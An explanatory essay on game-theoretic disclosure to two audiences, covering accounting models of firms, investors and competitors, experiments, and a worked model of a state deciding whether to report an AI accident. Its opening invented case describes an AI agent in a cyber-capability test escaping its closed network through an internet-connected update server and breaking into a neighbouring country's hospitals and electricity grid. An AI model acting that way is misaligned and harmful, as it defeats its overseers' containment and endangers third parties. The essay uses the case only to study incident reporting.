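# Accident warnings that also inform a rival: disclosure to two audiences, with AI incidents as the main case

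## The problem: one accident report, two readers

Disclosure to two audiences is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A person, firm or government knows something that one listener ought to hear, but another listener will hear it too and can use it against the speaker. Economists began with companies, whose announcements to investors also reach their competitors. Governments face the same problem after a dangerous accident. A prompt warning lets other countries protect themselves, but a hostile government can use it to work out how capable the country that issued it is or where its security failed.

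In an invented case, a national laboratory in Orland, a country with an advanced AI programme, is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without supervision, running commands and choosing each step based on the last. The test measures how well the agent breaks into computers, so the staff run it on a closed network of dummy machines. At ten on a Tuesday night, the agent finds that the server that supplies the dummy machines' software updates is also connected to the internet. It takes control of that server and uses it to enter the networks of a hospital group and an electricity distributor in neighbouring Tessia, through a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software. The laboratory's staff notice at noon on Wednesday and shut the agent down, but the programs it installed in Tessia are still running.

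If Tessia gets a report that same afternoon, its hospitals can switch off remote access, change their passwords and restore their machines from Monday's backups. Its electricity distributor can disconnect the computers that control the grid from its office network. Without the report, Tessia's engineers may take weeks to notice anything, and may then blame the wrong country.

Varn, a third state, competes with Orland in AI and in arms. Suppose it gets the report from the newspapers or from a spy in a Tessian ministry.

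| In the report | What Tessia does with it | What Varn learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in the remote-access software | Closes it | Orland's agent can find unknown flaws without help; any machine that still has this one is open to attack, in Orland too |
| The times of the break-out and the shutdown | Searches its logs from ten on Tuesday night | The laboratory took fourteen hours to notice |
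| The route out, through the update server | Blocks traffic from that server | Where the closed network touches the internet, which is useful to anyone who wants to steal the model |
| The task the agent was working on | Guesses which systems it went for next | Orland is testing AI for break-ins, and roughly how far the work has come |

Orland could perhaps leave out the route without hurting Tessia much. It cannot leave out the flaw.

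Orland is the sender, the state or firm that knows of the accident and decides whether to report it. Tessia is the warned party, which can act on the report to reduce the harm to itself, and Varn is the rival, which can use the report to Orland's disadvantage. The exposure cost is the loss Orland suffers if Varn acts on what it learns. Orland also gains by warning Tessia, say because the two countries' grids are connected and a blackout in Tessia would spread.

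If the agent had merely tried the update server once and failed, Orland could report that with almost no harm to itself, because Varn would learn next to nothing. But nobody in Tessia would need the report either. The problem is hard because, as accidents get worse, the neighbour's need for a warning and the rival's benefit from reading it tend to grow together. It is harder still when one state is both neighbour and rival, as with the United States and China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the US Treasury Secretary as saying that the two countries are setting up a channel so that each can promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents.

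### The basic concepts

Private information is what one party knows and the others do not. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the eve of the Russo-Japanese war of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, and his estimate was better informed, since Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses and Japanese leaders knew how much their army had improved in a decade. Fearon asks why Japan did not tell the Russians this, since they might then have offered better terms. He answers that the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and that a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Orland is in much the same position, because the details that would make a warning convincing would also inform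 a rival.

In game theory, a belief is the probability a party gives to something it cannot see, and it changes with the evidence. Suppose Varn's analysts think there is a 1 in 100 chance of an escape from Orland's laboratory in any given month. Then Tessia's hospitals all switch off remote access on the same afternoon. If that happens in half of the months with an escape and in 1 in 100 of the months without one, the analysts should now put the chance of an escape at about one in three, even though they have not read any report.

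An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. If Varn trusts Orland to report every accident, it takes silence to mean that nothing has happened. Orland would then do well to keep quiet after a grave accident, and Varn's belief would be wrong, so this is not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that Varn knows Orland hides its worst accidents, but thinks them so rare that probing the laboratory every time Orland is silent would waste effort. Orland does best to keep hiding them as long as its gain from warning is smaller than its exposure cost, and Varn does best to wait. Varn's belief about Orland is also true, so this is an equilibrium, though a bad one for Tessia.

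How much a reader can infer from a message depends on whether the sender could have made it up. Hard evidence is information that a sender can withhold but not falsify. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the examples of a company that shows share buyers an audited financial statement and a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. Neither has to show anything else. In the invented case, a copy of the program that the agent left on a hospital's computer is hard evidence, because Tessia's engineers can take it apart themselves.

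A claim is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Orland would like Varn to think that the agent was feeble and got lucky, whether or not that is true, so Varn should ignore Orland's claim that it was. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives the general rule that talk is not informative in any equilibrium if the sender always wants the same action from the listener, whatever the truth. But some cheap talk is worth believing, and Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) rejects both the view that all of it should be ignored and the view that communication generally leads to good outcomes. When Orland tells Tessia's hospitals to change their passwords tonight, they have every reason to do it, since Orland gains nothing if the change is unnecessary. Varn's presence as a second listener could affect whether the hospitals should believe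 the message, because Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) shows that an extra listener can either strengthen a speaker's credibility or ruin it.

Unravelling is the process by which readers take silence as the worst case, so that everyone ends up disclosing. Suppose restaurants in a town have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, equally common, and each can choose whether to hang its certificate in the window. A diner who sees no certificate at first assumes an average grade, 3, so restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs. An empty window then means a 1, a 2 or a 3, which averages 2, so the 3s put up their certificates. Now an empty window means 1.5 on average, and the 2s follow. Only the 1s are left, so diners know that an empty window means a 1.

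If this worked for accidents, hiding one would reveal it, and there would be little left to study. It doesn't, for two reasons. First, the restaurateurs all want their one audience to think better of them, whereas Orland wants Tessia alarmed and Varn unimpressed. Second, diners know that every restaurant has a grade, but Varn does not know whether there has been an accident, and Orland is usually silent because nothing has gone wrong.

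Silence can also mean that the government has not heard about the accident. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, written in October 2026 about the planned US-China channel, Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law or regulation specifically obliges AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents, though some states have passed reporting laws. For AI, the "sender" may therefore be two parties, a company that knows about the incident and a government that would issue the warning, and the company also has its own competitors to consider. This adds to the innocent explanations for silence that an outsider has to consider.

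### Exposure and other reasons for hiding an accident

Governments hide accidents for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a rival. A minister may fear for her job, or treasury officials may fear a claim for damages. Orland would have these reasons even if Varn did not exist, and even if it published only one sentence admitting fault, with no technical content. Exposure cost is different because it comes from what a particular reader does with the information.

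Carnegie and Carson make this the test in *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book project on how states handle sensitive information. They call the harm "adaptation costs" and say explicitly that disclosure does not always cause it. A state may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but lack the money to move them underground. Or the secret may be about to leak anyway, in which case publishing it does little harm. They treat domestic politics as a separate consideration, and they speak of a disclosure dilemma only where sharing has both a real benefit and real adaptation costs. On their test, Orland has no dilemma if Varn already knows about the update server, or if the laboratory disconnected it on Wednesday afternoon and Varn can't use the rest of the information. The minister might still resign, but the test does not count domestic politics.

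The distinction matters for the remedy. A promise from Tessia not to sue would remove the fear of damages but would not reduce the harm from exposure. Rebuilding the closed network before reporting would reduce that harm, but it would delay the warning and would not help the minister.

From outside, though, a state that withholds information for security reasons can look the same as one that is hiding wrongdoing. Carnegie and Carson describe a shipbuilding trade dispute in which South Korea refused to hand over its firms' input costs, saying that competitors would profit. The European Union could not tell whether the figures were commercially sensitive or incriminating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a far worse misreading. In its account, Iraq had no violation to hide after the Gulf War, but it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed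 the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman argue that their continuing suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

### Where the idea came from

The economists' version starts with a company that has a promising invention and no money to develop it. If it describes the invention fully to investors, its competitors read the description too. If it says nothing, investors cannot tell it from a company with no invention. Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter worked on this case from 1980, and their 1983 paper, *Innovation and Communication*, set it among firms racing each other in research. The company can show its quality only by disclosing information that its competitors can also use directly. Each disclosure lowers the value of what it has kept private, because it changes how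 likely its competitors are to succeed and how soon. Bhattacharya and Ritter studied partial disclosure as a solution, in which the company gives away some of its knowledge and investors draw conclusions from its willingness to do so. Accounting scholars later added the competitor to the theory of company reports. For example, Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model has investors and one opponent reading the same statement.

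Not all of this transfers to states. Bhattacharya and Ritter's company wants to impress its investors, whereas Orland only needs Tessia to be safe. A company also works under auditors and securities law, which make much of what it publishes hard evidence, but no auditor checks Orland's laboratory on Tessia's behalf. The harm from disclosure does carry over, because a rival can use what it reads to get into the laboratory, just as a competitor can use it to get to market sooner.

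International relations scholars came to the problem by studying intelligence disclosures. When the Kennedy administration published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won support at home and put pressure on Moscow, but it also showed Moscow how American intelligence worked. Carnegie and Carson quote an American memorandum of March 1963 which concluded that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The states they study mostly expose someone else's wrongdoing, so the benefit differs in kind from Orland's, although Carnegie and Carson allow that the informed state and the violator can be the same.

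The problem has also been studied in arms control. In the simplest example, from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a state can prove that its bases hold no banned weapon only by revealing where they are, which makes them possible targets. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They find it between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that it feared would expose its military weaknesses, and in nearly every superpower negotiation of the Cold War. They note that voluntary reports can also expose a state, because the other side may infer what was left out. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) extends the argument to AI, where even a record of when a country's chips were out of service could show a rival how reliable its computing base is.

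In these cases of inspection and intelligence, the sender can take its time and refuse for years, whereas Orland has only an afternoon to decide. Its accident raises three questions that the older literature answers only in part. Which accidents does a state report when a rival is reading? Which does it hide? And what would change its choice: how the warning is worded, who receives it, or how likely the rival thought an accident was beforehand?

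## Disclosure models with a firm, its investors and a competitor

Accounting scholars were the first to work out in full what a sender reports and what it hides when a rival is also reading. In their models, the sender is a firm that has hard evidence of its own value and either shows it or says nothing. Investors take the place of the warned party, but they use the information only to price the firm. The rival is a competitor or an outsider that could become one. Newman and Sansing (1993) studied firms that are allowed to give vague reports. In the examples below, values run from 0 to 1 and are all equally likely, so investors who know nothing about a firm price it at 0.5.

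### A fixed cost of disclosing

A restaurant can display its hygiene certificate for free, but a firm may have to pay an auditor before anyone believes its figures. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper, *Discretionary Disclosure*, shows that such a cost stops the unravelling partway, so that firms with good enough news disclose it and the rest stay silent.

Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs 0.1. Investors first price every silent firm at 0.5, so firms worth more than 0.6 gain by disclosing. The remaining silent firms are worth 0.3 on average, so those worth more than 0.4 disclose too. The average then falls to 0.2 and the cut-off to 0.3. Further rounds lower the cut-off to 0.25 and then 0.225, and it settles at 0.2. Investors then price a silent firm at 0.1, and a firm worth exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether or not it discloses. With values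 spread this way, the cut-off is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 nobody discloses.

Disclosure doesn't benefit the firms as a group. Investors value them correctly on average whatever the firms do, so disclosure only moves value from bad firms to good ones, and four firms in five pay 0.1 to disclose. Smith concludes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from a Stanford course, that a firm would do best to commit never to disclose. It would have to commit before learning its own value, because a firm that knows it is worth 0.9 wants to prove it.

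In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs a firm the same whatever figure it discloses. Smith mentions this as a common criticism, and it matters a good deal here. An audit fee may well be the same for every firm, but an exposure cost depends on the figure, because a competitor who reads that a firm is nearly worthless will leave it alone.

### A competitor who reads the same figures

In Wagenhofer's *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (1990), disclosure itself is free, and any cost comes from a competitor's decision. Suijs's *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (1999) restates the model compactly. Investors and the competitor both see either the firm's figure or its silence, and they form the same belief about the firm's value. If that belief is at least K, the exploitation threshold, the competitor does something harmful, such as entering the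 firm's market, and the firm loses C. If the belief is lower, the competitor stays away. C is the exposure cost, which accounting papers call a proprietary cost.

Let m be the price of a silent firm, which has to equal the average value of the firms that stay silent. Suppose m is below K, so the competitor leaves silent firms alone.

A firm worth less than K can disclose without provoking the competitor. It gets its own value if it discloses and m if it stays silent, so it stays silent if it is worth less than m. A firm worth K or more provokes the competitor by disclosing and is left with its value minus C, so it stays silent if it is worth less than m + C. Firms therefore hide values from 0 to m and from K to m + C, and disclose those between m and K and those above m + C.

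It remains to find m. The lower stretch has length m and midpoint m/2. The upper one has length m + C − K and midpoint (K + m + C)/2. Their average, weighted by length, must come out at m:

m = [m²/2 + ((m + C)² − K²)/2] / (2m + C − K)

which simplifies to

m² − mK + (K² − C²)/2 = 0.

With K = 0.6 and C = 0.5, this becomes m² − 0.6m + 0.055 = 0, which has solutions 0.487 and 0.113. At m = 0.487, firms worth up to 0.487 hide, and so do firms worth between 0.6 and 0.987.

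| Firm's value | What it gets by disclosing | What it gets by silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.487 | Silent |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.487 | Discloses |
| 0.65 | 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.487 | Silent |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.487 | Silent |
| 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.487 | Discloses |

The firms worth 0.65 and 0.90 can hide only because low-value firms also keep quiet. If only firms worth 0.6 or more were silent, the competitor would know that every silent firm was worth attacking. The low-value firms keep quiet because investors can't tell them from the valuable firms and so overprice them. The competitor knows that about 44 per cent of silent firms are worth attacking, but it can't tell which ones, and the average silent firm is not worth attacking.

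That cover depends on bad firms wanting to be mistaken for better ones. A state that had a trivial accident seems to have no reason to want its neighbours to suspect a grave one, so in a version of the model for states the cover would need another source.

### Three equilibria from the same numbers

The other solution, m = 0.113, is also an equilibrium, though hardly anyone hides in it. So is full disclosure. If everyone is expected to disclose, readers may take an unexpected silence to mean a value of 0, and then no firm gains by keeping quiet. (If C were larger than K, the worst reading of silence would be a value of exactly K, because a silent firm would then be just valuable enough to provoke the competitor.)

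| Equilibrium | Hidden values | Share of firms hidden | Average loss to the competitor, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | None | 0% | 0.200 |
| m = 0.113 | 0 to 0.113 and 0.6 to 0.613 | 12.6% | 0.194 |
| m = 0.487 | 0 to 0.487 and 0.6 to 0.987 | 87.4% | 0.006 |

The same K and C are compatible with nearly every firm hiding and with none hiding. Predicting what a firm will say requires knowing both how much damage a competitor could do and what people in that market take silence to mean. Each reading of silence leads firms to behave in a way that makes it correct. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, objects to the whole approach because full disclosure always remains an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model, so the model doesn't really establish that competition makes firms secretive.

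If firms could settle on one of the three equilibria, they would choose m = 0.487, because no firm does worse there than in the other two and most do better. The equilibrium at 0.113 also looks fragile. Suppose readers start with a guess about silent firms, firms respond, and readers revise the guess, as the diners did with the hygiene certificates. A first guess of 0.5 moves to 0.494 and then settles at 0.487. A guess of 0.3 rises to 0.37, then to 0.42, and also settles at 0.487. But a guess of 0.11 falls to 0.10, then to 0.055, and keeps falling until every firm discloses. The published model doesn't include this process of revision, so the result is only suggestive. If people do learn in roughly this way, markets would end up either very secretive or completely open, depending on readers' first guess.

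In all three equilibria, firms worth between 0.487 and 0.6 disclose, because they are worth more than the average silent firm but not enough to provoke the competitor. There is also no equilibrium in which every firm stays silent. If all firms did, investors would price them at 0.5, and a firm worth 0.55 could gain by disclosing its value without provoking the competitor.

The size of C matters too. With K at 0.6 and C below about 0.42, the equation has no solution and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. So few valuable firms would hide that the average silent firm would be poor, the better silent firms would disclose, and silence would unravel as it did for the restaurants. At C = 0.5, a few firms at the very top are valuable enough to disclose despite the damage. From a C of about 0.51 upwards, there is an equilibrium in which every firm worth 0.6 or more hides and only firms of middling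 value disclose. Smith has this case in mind when he summarises Wagenhofer's result as disclosure of moderate values only.

### Both costs at once

Suijs then put Verrecchia's fixed cost and Wagenhofer's competitor into one model. Its result does not lie between those of the two earlier models.

A fixed cost of disclosure, however small, rules out full disclosure. Suppose every firm disclosed at a cost of 0.1, with K and C as before. Readers would value a silent firm at 0 at worst, so a firm worth 0.05 would rather stay silent than pay 0.1 to prove its value.

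Complete silence becomes possible, though neither model produces it alone at these costs. With a fixed cost of 0.1, Suijs finds it when K is above 0.5 and at most 0.6, and C is at least 0.4. The running example, with K = 0.6 and C = 0.5, just qualifies. When every firm is silent, investors price each one at 0.5 and the competitor stays away. A firm worth a little less than 0.6 can disclose without attracting the competitor, but the fixed cost leaves it with no more than 0.5. A firm worth 1 would attract the competitor and be left with 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. No firm gains by disclosing. Working through the other possibilities shows that complete silence is the only equilibrium in this example, at least if firms of equal value act alike. The fixed cost alone would hide only the bottom fifth of firms. Combined with the competitor's threat, it hides all of them, because the middling firms that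 would disclose under that threat alone now stay silent too.

When the competitor is easily tempted to attack, firms of middling value can be the only ones that stay silent. Suppose K is 0.2, with C still 0.5 and the fixed cost 0.1. In one equilibrium, firms worth between 0.2 and 0.4 stay silent, and the competitor attacks any silent firm. These firms stay silent only to save the 0.1. Firms worth less than 0.2 now pay to disclose, because proving that they aren't worth attacking saves them 0.5. Suijs notes that neither of the older models allows for this pattern.

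### Entrants and established competitors

*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) centres on this use of bad news as protection. An established firm has either good or bad news about its market. Disclosing good news would raise its share price but might attract a competitor, while disclosing bad news would lower the price and keep the competitor out.

This can go either way, as an invented example shows. A firm is worth 12 in a good market and 6 in a bad one, and it loses 5 if a competitor enters. The competitor enters if it thinks the chance of a good market is above 40 per cent.

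Suppose outsiders initially put that chance at 60 per cent. If all firms stayed silent, investors would price each of them at 9.6, the competitor would enter, and each would be left with 4.6. A firm in a bad market does better by disclosing its bad news, because it keeps its 6. Once these firms have disclosed, silence reveals good news. The threat of entry therefore forces disclosure, starting with the firms that have the worst news.

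Suppose instead that outsiders initially put the probability of good news at 20 per cent. If all firms are silent, investors price them at 7.2 and the competitor stays out. A firm with good news stays silent because disclosing would bring the competitor in and leave the firm with only 12 − 5 = 7. A firm with bad news also stays silent, since it would get 6 by disclosing. Full disclosure is an equilibrium too, because if everyone read silence as bad news, a silent firm would be worth only 6. Matsuno confirms that Darrough and Stoughton's own model has several equilibria.

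Smith states the general result similarly. The firm discloses everything when outsiders are optimistic or entry costs are low. When outsiders are pessimistic or entry costs are high, it stays silent or discloses only part of what it knows, because the competitor's decision then depends on what the firm discloses. The rival's prior beliefs can therefore determine whether the firm reports at all.

The 1990 paper concluded that the threat of entry encourages disclosure. In *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, Darrough (1993) concedes that the paper's design gives too much weight to keeping competitors out, and she quotes Verrecchia's objection that a game of this kind exaggerates how useful bad news is. Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, replaced the two kinds of news with continuous ranges to model the manager's motives more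 fully, since real managers sometimes reveal and sometimes withhold both good and bad news.

When a competitor is already in the market, whether a firm wants to disclose news depends on what the competitor can do in response. For example, a firm may have found a way to cut its production costs. If the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the competitor expects the firm to produce more and cuts its own output, so the firm benefits from disclosing. If they compete on price, the competitor expects a lower price and lowers its own, so disclosing hurts the firm. Darrough finds that firms would commit in advance to sharing such cost news when they compete on quantity but not when they compete on price. The reverse holds for news about customers' demand.

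Once firms have the news, they may not want to follow the disclosure policy they would have agreed to in advance. Firms that compete on quantity would not promise to share what they know about demand. But Darrough finds that if they have made no promise either way, they disclose practically all of it, because a competitor who knows they have the information will guess why they are withholding it. Firms that compete on price withhold news about their costs much more often, especially if their products are close substitutes.

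When competition is measured by how similar the products are, more competition leads to less disclosure, the opposite of the result in the entry game. Matsuno gets the same result from a model in which the leading firm decides whether to publish its production plan. The firm publishes only when its private information about demand is bad, and less often the more similar the products are. Carmakers face this choice. Toyota regularly publishes the number of vehicles it plans to build, while BMW gave its expected deliveries of electrified cars in its 2021 report and stopped the next year.

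### Tests with students and evidence from company filings

Testing these models requires knowing what the silent firms knew, which is seldom possible outside a laboratory. King and Wallin ran a series of experiments in which a student playing a manager could show or hide the value of an asset before other students bid for it. When the bidders knew that the manager was informed, and the rules forbade lying, managers disclosed fully. In 1995 they added an opponent, as in Wagenhofer's model, and the results fit partial disclosure better than full disclosure. This is the most direct test of the two-audience model, but the experimenters fixed the opponent's behaviour in advance, so it shows how managers respond to a threat but not whether a real competitor would carry it out.

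*Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) reports experiments in which a person played the competitor and there were no investors. The experiments also varied how sure the competitor could be that there was anything to disclose.

Every model so far has assumed that outsiders know the firm has a figure to show. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985, as did Jung and Kwon in 1988. Suppose that disclosure is free, firms' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one firm in five has no information and can't prove it. Firms with bad figures can pass as uninformed firms, which are worth 0.5 on average. The unravelling therefore stops with informed firms worth less than about 0.31 still hiding their figures. If only one firm in ten is uninformed, that threshold falls to about 0.24.

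Ackert and her colleagues recruited 96 students, nearly all in business or economics, and ran two experiments of six sessions each. In every session, four students played managers and four played competitors in another room, and the experimenters formed new pairs for each of 16 rounds. Both players chose how much to produce, and the price was 20 minus their total output. The unit cost was 2, 4 or 6, each equally likely. The manager learned the cost with a probability of 100, 90 or 70 per cent, depending on the session, and then sent the competitor either the true figure or a question mark.

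In the first experiment, both players had the same cost, so a low cost was also good news for the competitor, who would produce more on learning of it. Theory predicted that managers who might be uninformed would reveal a cost of 4 or 6 and hide a cost of 2. Managers did disclose bad news more often than good, and the cost had a statistically significant effect on disclosure (p < 0.03). Competitors cut production when told the cost was 6 and raised it when told it was 2, but did not change it significantly when told it was 4.

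In the second experiment, the uncertain cost affected only the manager's firm. Managers should now have disclosed low costs to get the competitor to produce less, but neither the cost nor the chance of being informed about it had a significant effect on what they disclosed. The competitors didn't respond to the disclosures either, and Ackert and colleagues suggest that managers may have noticed that disclosure made no difference.

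The theory fit worst in the sessions where everybody knew that the manager was informed. It predicts full disclosure there, as with the restaurants, but in both experiments these managers stayed silent more often than they disclosed. In the first, they disclosed less than managers who might have been uninformed. The small stakes may partly explain this. A manager who hid a cost of 2 from a competitor who then assumed the average cost would have earned about 40 of the experiment's francs in that round instead of 36, a difference of about 25 US cents. But small stakes alone would not explain why managers disclosed less when silence was easiest to see through. People evidently do not always assume the worst when someone stays silent, and a sender who expects that can hide more than the unravelling argument implies.

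Evidence from real firms agrees with the first experiment, though less clearly. Matsuno lists six studies, published between 2010 and 2021, which find that firms disclose less where competition is stronger. Smith cites three studies of omissions that outsiders can see. Two show that American firms often black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the securities regulator. In the third, managers on conference calls with analysts refuse some questions about amounts, places and times, and the researchers attribute the refusals to a wish to protect proprietary information. Redactions are good evidence that firms are hiding something but weaker evidence of the motive, since a manager might black out a clause that would annoy shareholders as readily as one that would help a competitor. A study of firms that withhold the results of separate divisions attributes this to both competitors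 and managers' own interests.

The models are worst at explaining why managers disclose bad news. They predict that a manager who cares only about today's share price will withhold it, but in practice managers often publish it. In 2020, Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma estimated such models on company forecasts and could not account for how often the forecasts were bad. Smith suggests some motives that the models leave out, such as wanting a reputation for candour, fearing a lawsuit if the news comes out late, or hoping that a gloomy forecast will keep competitors away.

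## When a state hides an accident that a rival could exploit: a worked model

In Wagenhofer's model, valuable firms can hide because low-value firms also keep quiet. Orland can hide an accident because it also keeps quiet in months without one, and Varn cannot tell these months apart. Similarly, firms in Dye's model can hide information because other firms have none to disclose.

The model below combines the rival from Wagenhofer's model with the cover for silence from Dye's and applies them to a state. It is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not measure any real country.

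### The set-up

Each month, an accident happens at Orland's laboratory with probability q. Its severity, s, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Orland reports the accident, Tessia protects itself, and Orland gains 10s because trouble in Tessia would spread to Orland. Varn also reads the report. If s is at least 0.3, Varn exploits what it has learned and Orland loses 6. If s is below 0.3, Varn doesn't act because exploiting the information isn't worth the effort.

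If Orland says nothing, Varn probes the laboratory only if it thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance of an accident worth exploiting. This rule would make sense if Varn lost 1 on every probe and gained 5 whenever there was such an accident. If Varn probes after a hidden accident, Orland loses the same 6.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Orland's gain from warning, per unit of severity | 10 |
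| C | Exposure cost | 6 |
| K | Severity from which Varn exploits a reported accident | 0.3 |
| t | How sure Varn must be before it acts on silence | 0.2 |
| q | Probability of an accident in a given month | 0.1 at first |

Orland can prove that an accident happened, but it cannot prove that there was no accident. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) makes a similar assumption in the closest published model with a state as the sender. In that model, a country can show a positive test for a disease but cannot show that it is safe, because negative results are very easy to fake.

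### When accidents are rare

Suppose first that Varn ignores silence, so that Orland gets 0 by keeping quiet.

| Severity | What Orland gets by reporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | Reports |
| 0.35 | 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 | Silent |
| 0.50 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Silent |
| 0.70 | 7 − 6 = 1 | Reports |
| 0.90 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Reports |

Orland reports every accident below 0.3, since Varn won't react. It hides accidents from 0.3 to 0.6. Above 0.6 it reports again, because its own gain from protecting Tessia exceeds its loss from exposure.

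Varn must also be right to ignore silence. In 1,000 months with q at 0.1, there are about 100 accidents, of which Orland hides 30. Orland is also silent in the 900 months without an accident, so Varn would find something worth exploiting in 30 of the 930 silent months, or 3.2 per cent. That is far below 20 per cent, so Varn leaves Orland alone and neither side gains by changing course.

In general, the hidden range runs from K to C/a. It disappears if C/a is no larger than K, which gives the condition for full reporting:

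a·K ≥ C

Orland hides nothing if it gains at least as much from reporting the mildest accident that Varn would exploit as it loses from the exposure. With K at 0.3 and a at 10, this requires C to be 3 or less. Accidents just above K are the hardest to get reported, because they bring the full loss from exposure but only a small gain from warning.

### When the rival expects accidents

Now suppose accidents happen in half of all months, so that q is 0.5. If Orland still hid everything from 0.3 to 0.6, then 15 months in 100 would be silent because of a hidden accident and 50 because there was none. Varn would put the chance of a hidden accident at 15/65, or 23 per cent, and would probe. But if Varn probed after every silence, Orland would lose 6 whether it reported an accident or hid it, so it would report everything to gain from warning Tessia. Silence would then mean that no accident had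 happened, and Varn would waste its probes. So Varn can't always ignore silence or always probe after it.

In equilibrium, Varn probes after some silences and not others, without any pattern that Orland could predict. Orland hides accidents from 0.3 to 0.55, and Varn probes one silent month in twelve. For this to hold, each side must be indifferent at the right point:

- At a severity of 0.55, Orland gets 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 by reporting. If it keeps quiet, it loses 6 one time in twelve, which is also −0.5 on average. It prefers silence for anything from 0.3 to 0.55 and a report for anything above.
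- In 100 months, Orland hides 12.5 accidents and has nothing to report in 50. The chance that silence conceals an accident is 12.5/62.5, exactly 20 per cent, so Varn does equally well by probing or waiting.

The simple equilibrium fails once q passes about 0.45. Above that value, Varn's suspicion determines the width of the hidden range, which is t/(1 − t) × (1 − q)/q, and Varn probes just often enough to keep Orland hiding a range of that width.

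| q | Hidden range | How often Varn acts on silence | Hidden accidents per 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Never | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.55 | 1 time in 12 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.33 | 45% of the time | 2.5 |
| 1 | None | (Orland is never silent) | 0 |

At q = 1, everyone knows an accident has happened. Silence could hide only how severe it was, and Varn would take silence as a sign that the accident was worth exploiting, so Orland reports everything, as the restaurants did with their certificates. Tessia therefore benefits in one respect when accidents are expected, because Orland reports a larger share of them. But Tessia is still worse off at q = 0.5 than at q = 0.1, because there are so many more accidents to hide.

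Malani and Laxminarayan reach a related result for epidemics. In their model, a country that reports an outbreak gets medical help from the World Health Organization (WHO) but suffers trade sanctions. Its neighbours may also restrict trade before any report, for fear that it is hiding something. The country reports if

S − R ≤ Δp·y

where S is the cost of the sanctions that follow a report, R the cost of the restrictions it suffers anyway, Δp the fall in the chance of an epidemic thanks to WHO's help, and y the epidemic's toll at home. Suppose that help cuts the chance from 30 to 10 per cent and that an epidemic would cost the country 50, so that help is worth 10. If sanctions cost 15, the country hides the outbreak. If its neighbours' suspicions already cost it 6, reporting costs only 9 more and the country reports. All outbreaks in the basic model are equally serious, so either every country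 reports or none does. A hidden range appears only when accidents differ in severity.

### What the hidden range costs the warned party

At q = 0.1, Orland hides 30 per cent of accidents, all of middling severity. If the value of protection is proportional to severity, Tessia loses 27 per cent of what it would gain from full reporting.

Tessia may lose much more from a hidden accident than Orland saves by hiding it. Suppose that protection is worth 50 per unit of severity to Tessia, five times what it is worth to Orland. The average hidden accident has a severity of 0.45. By hiding it, Orland avoids a net loss of 1.5, and Tessia loses protection worth 22.5. If Orland counted Tessia's gain as its own, it would report every accident, since even one of severity 0.3 would bring a combined gain of 18 against a loss of 6.

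Tessia could therefore afford to pay for reports. A payment of 3 per report would lead Orland to report everything, since by reporting an accident of 0.3 it would gain 3 + 3 and lose 6. At q = 0.1, the payments would cost Tessia 0.3 a month on average and bring it extra protection worth about 0.68. The weakness is that Orland would also be paid for accidents it had made up, if it wasn't caught.

Tessia may suffer in another way, because a state that expects to hide what it finds has less reason to look. Malani and Laxminarayan find that countries that would not report an outbreak invest nothing in detecting one. They assume a country can't contain an outbreak by itself, so their result is too strong for Orland, which wants to find a runaway agent in order to shut it down. But Orland may not bother to trace every machine in Tessia that the agent reached.

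### Raising the gain or lowering the cost

| Change from the first example | Hidden range | Protection Tessia loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.6 | 27% |
| Gain from warning rises from 10 to 15, or exposure cost falls from 6 to 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 7% |
| Gain rises to 20, or cost falls to 3 | None | 0% |
| Varn exploits accidents only from 0.45 up | 0.45 to 0.6 | 16% |
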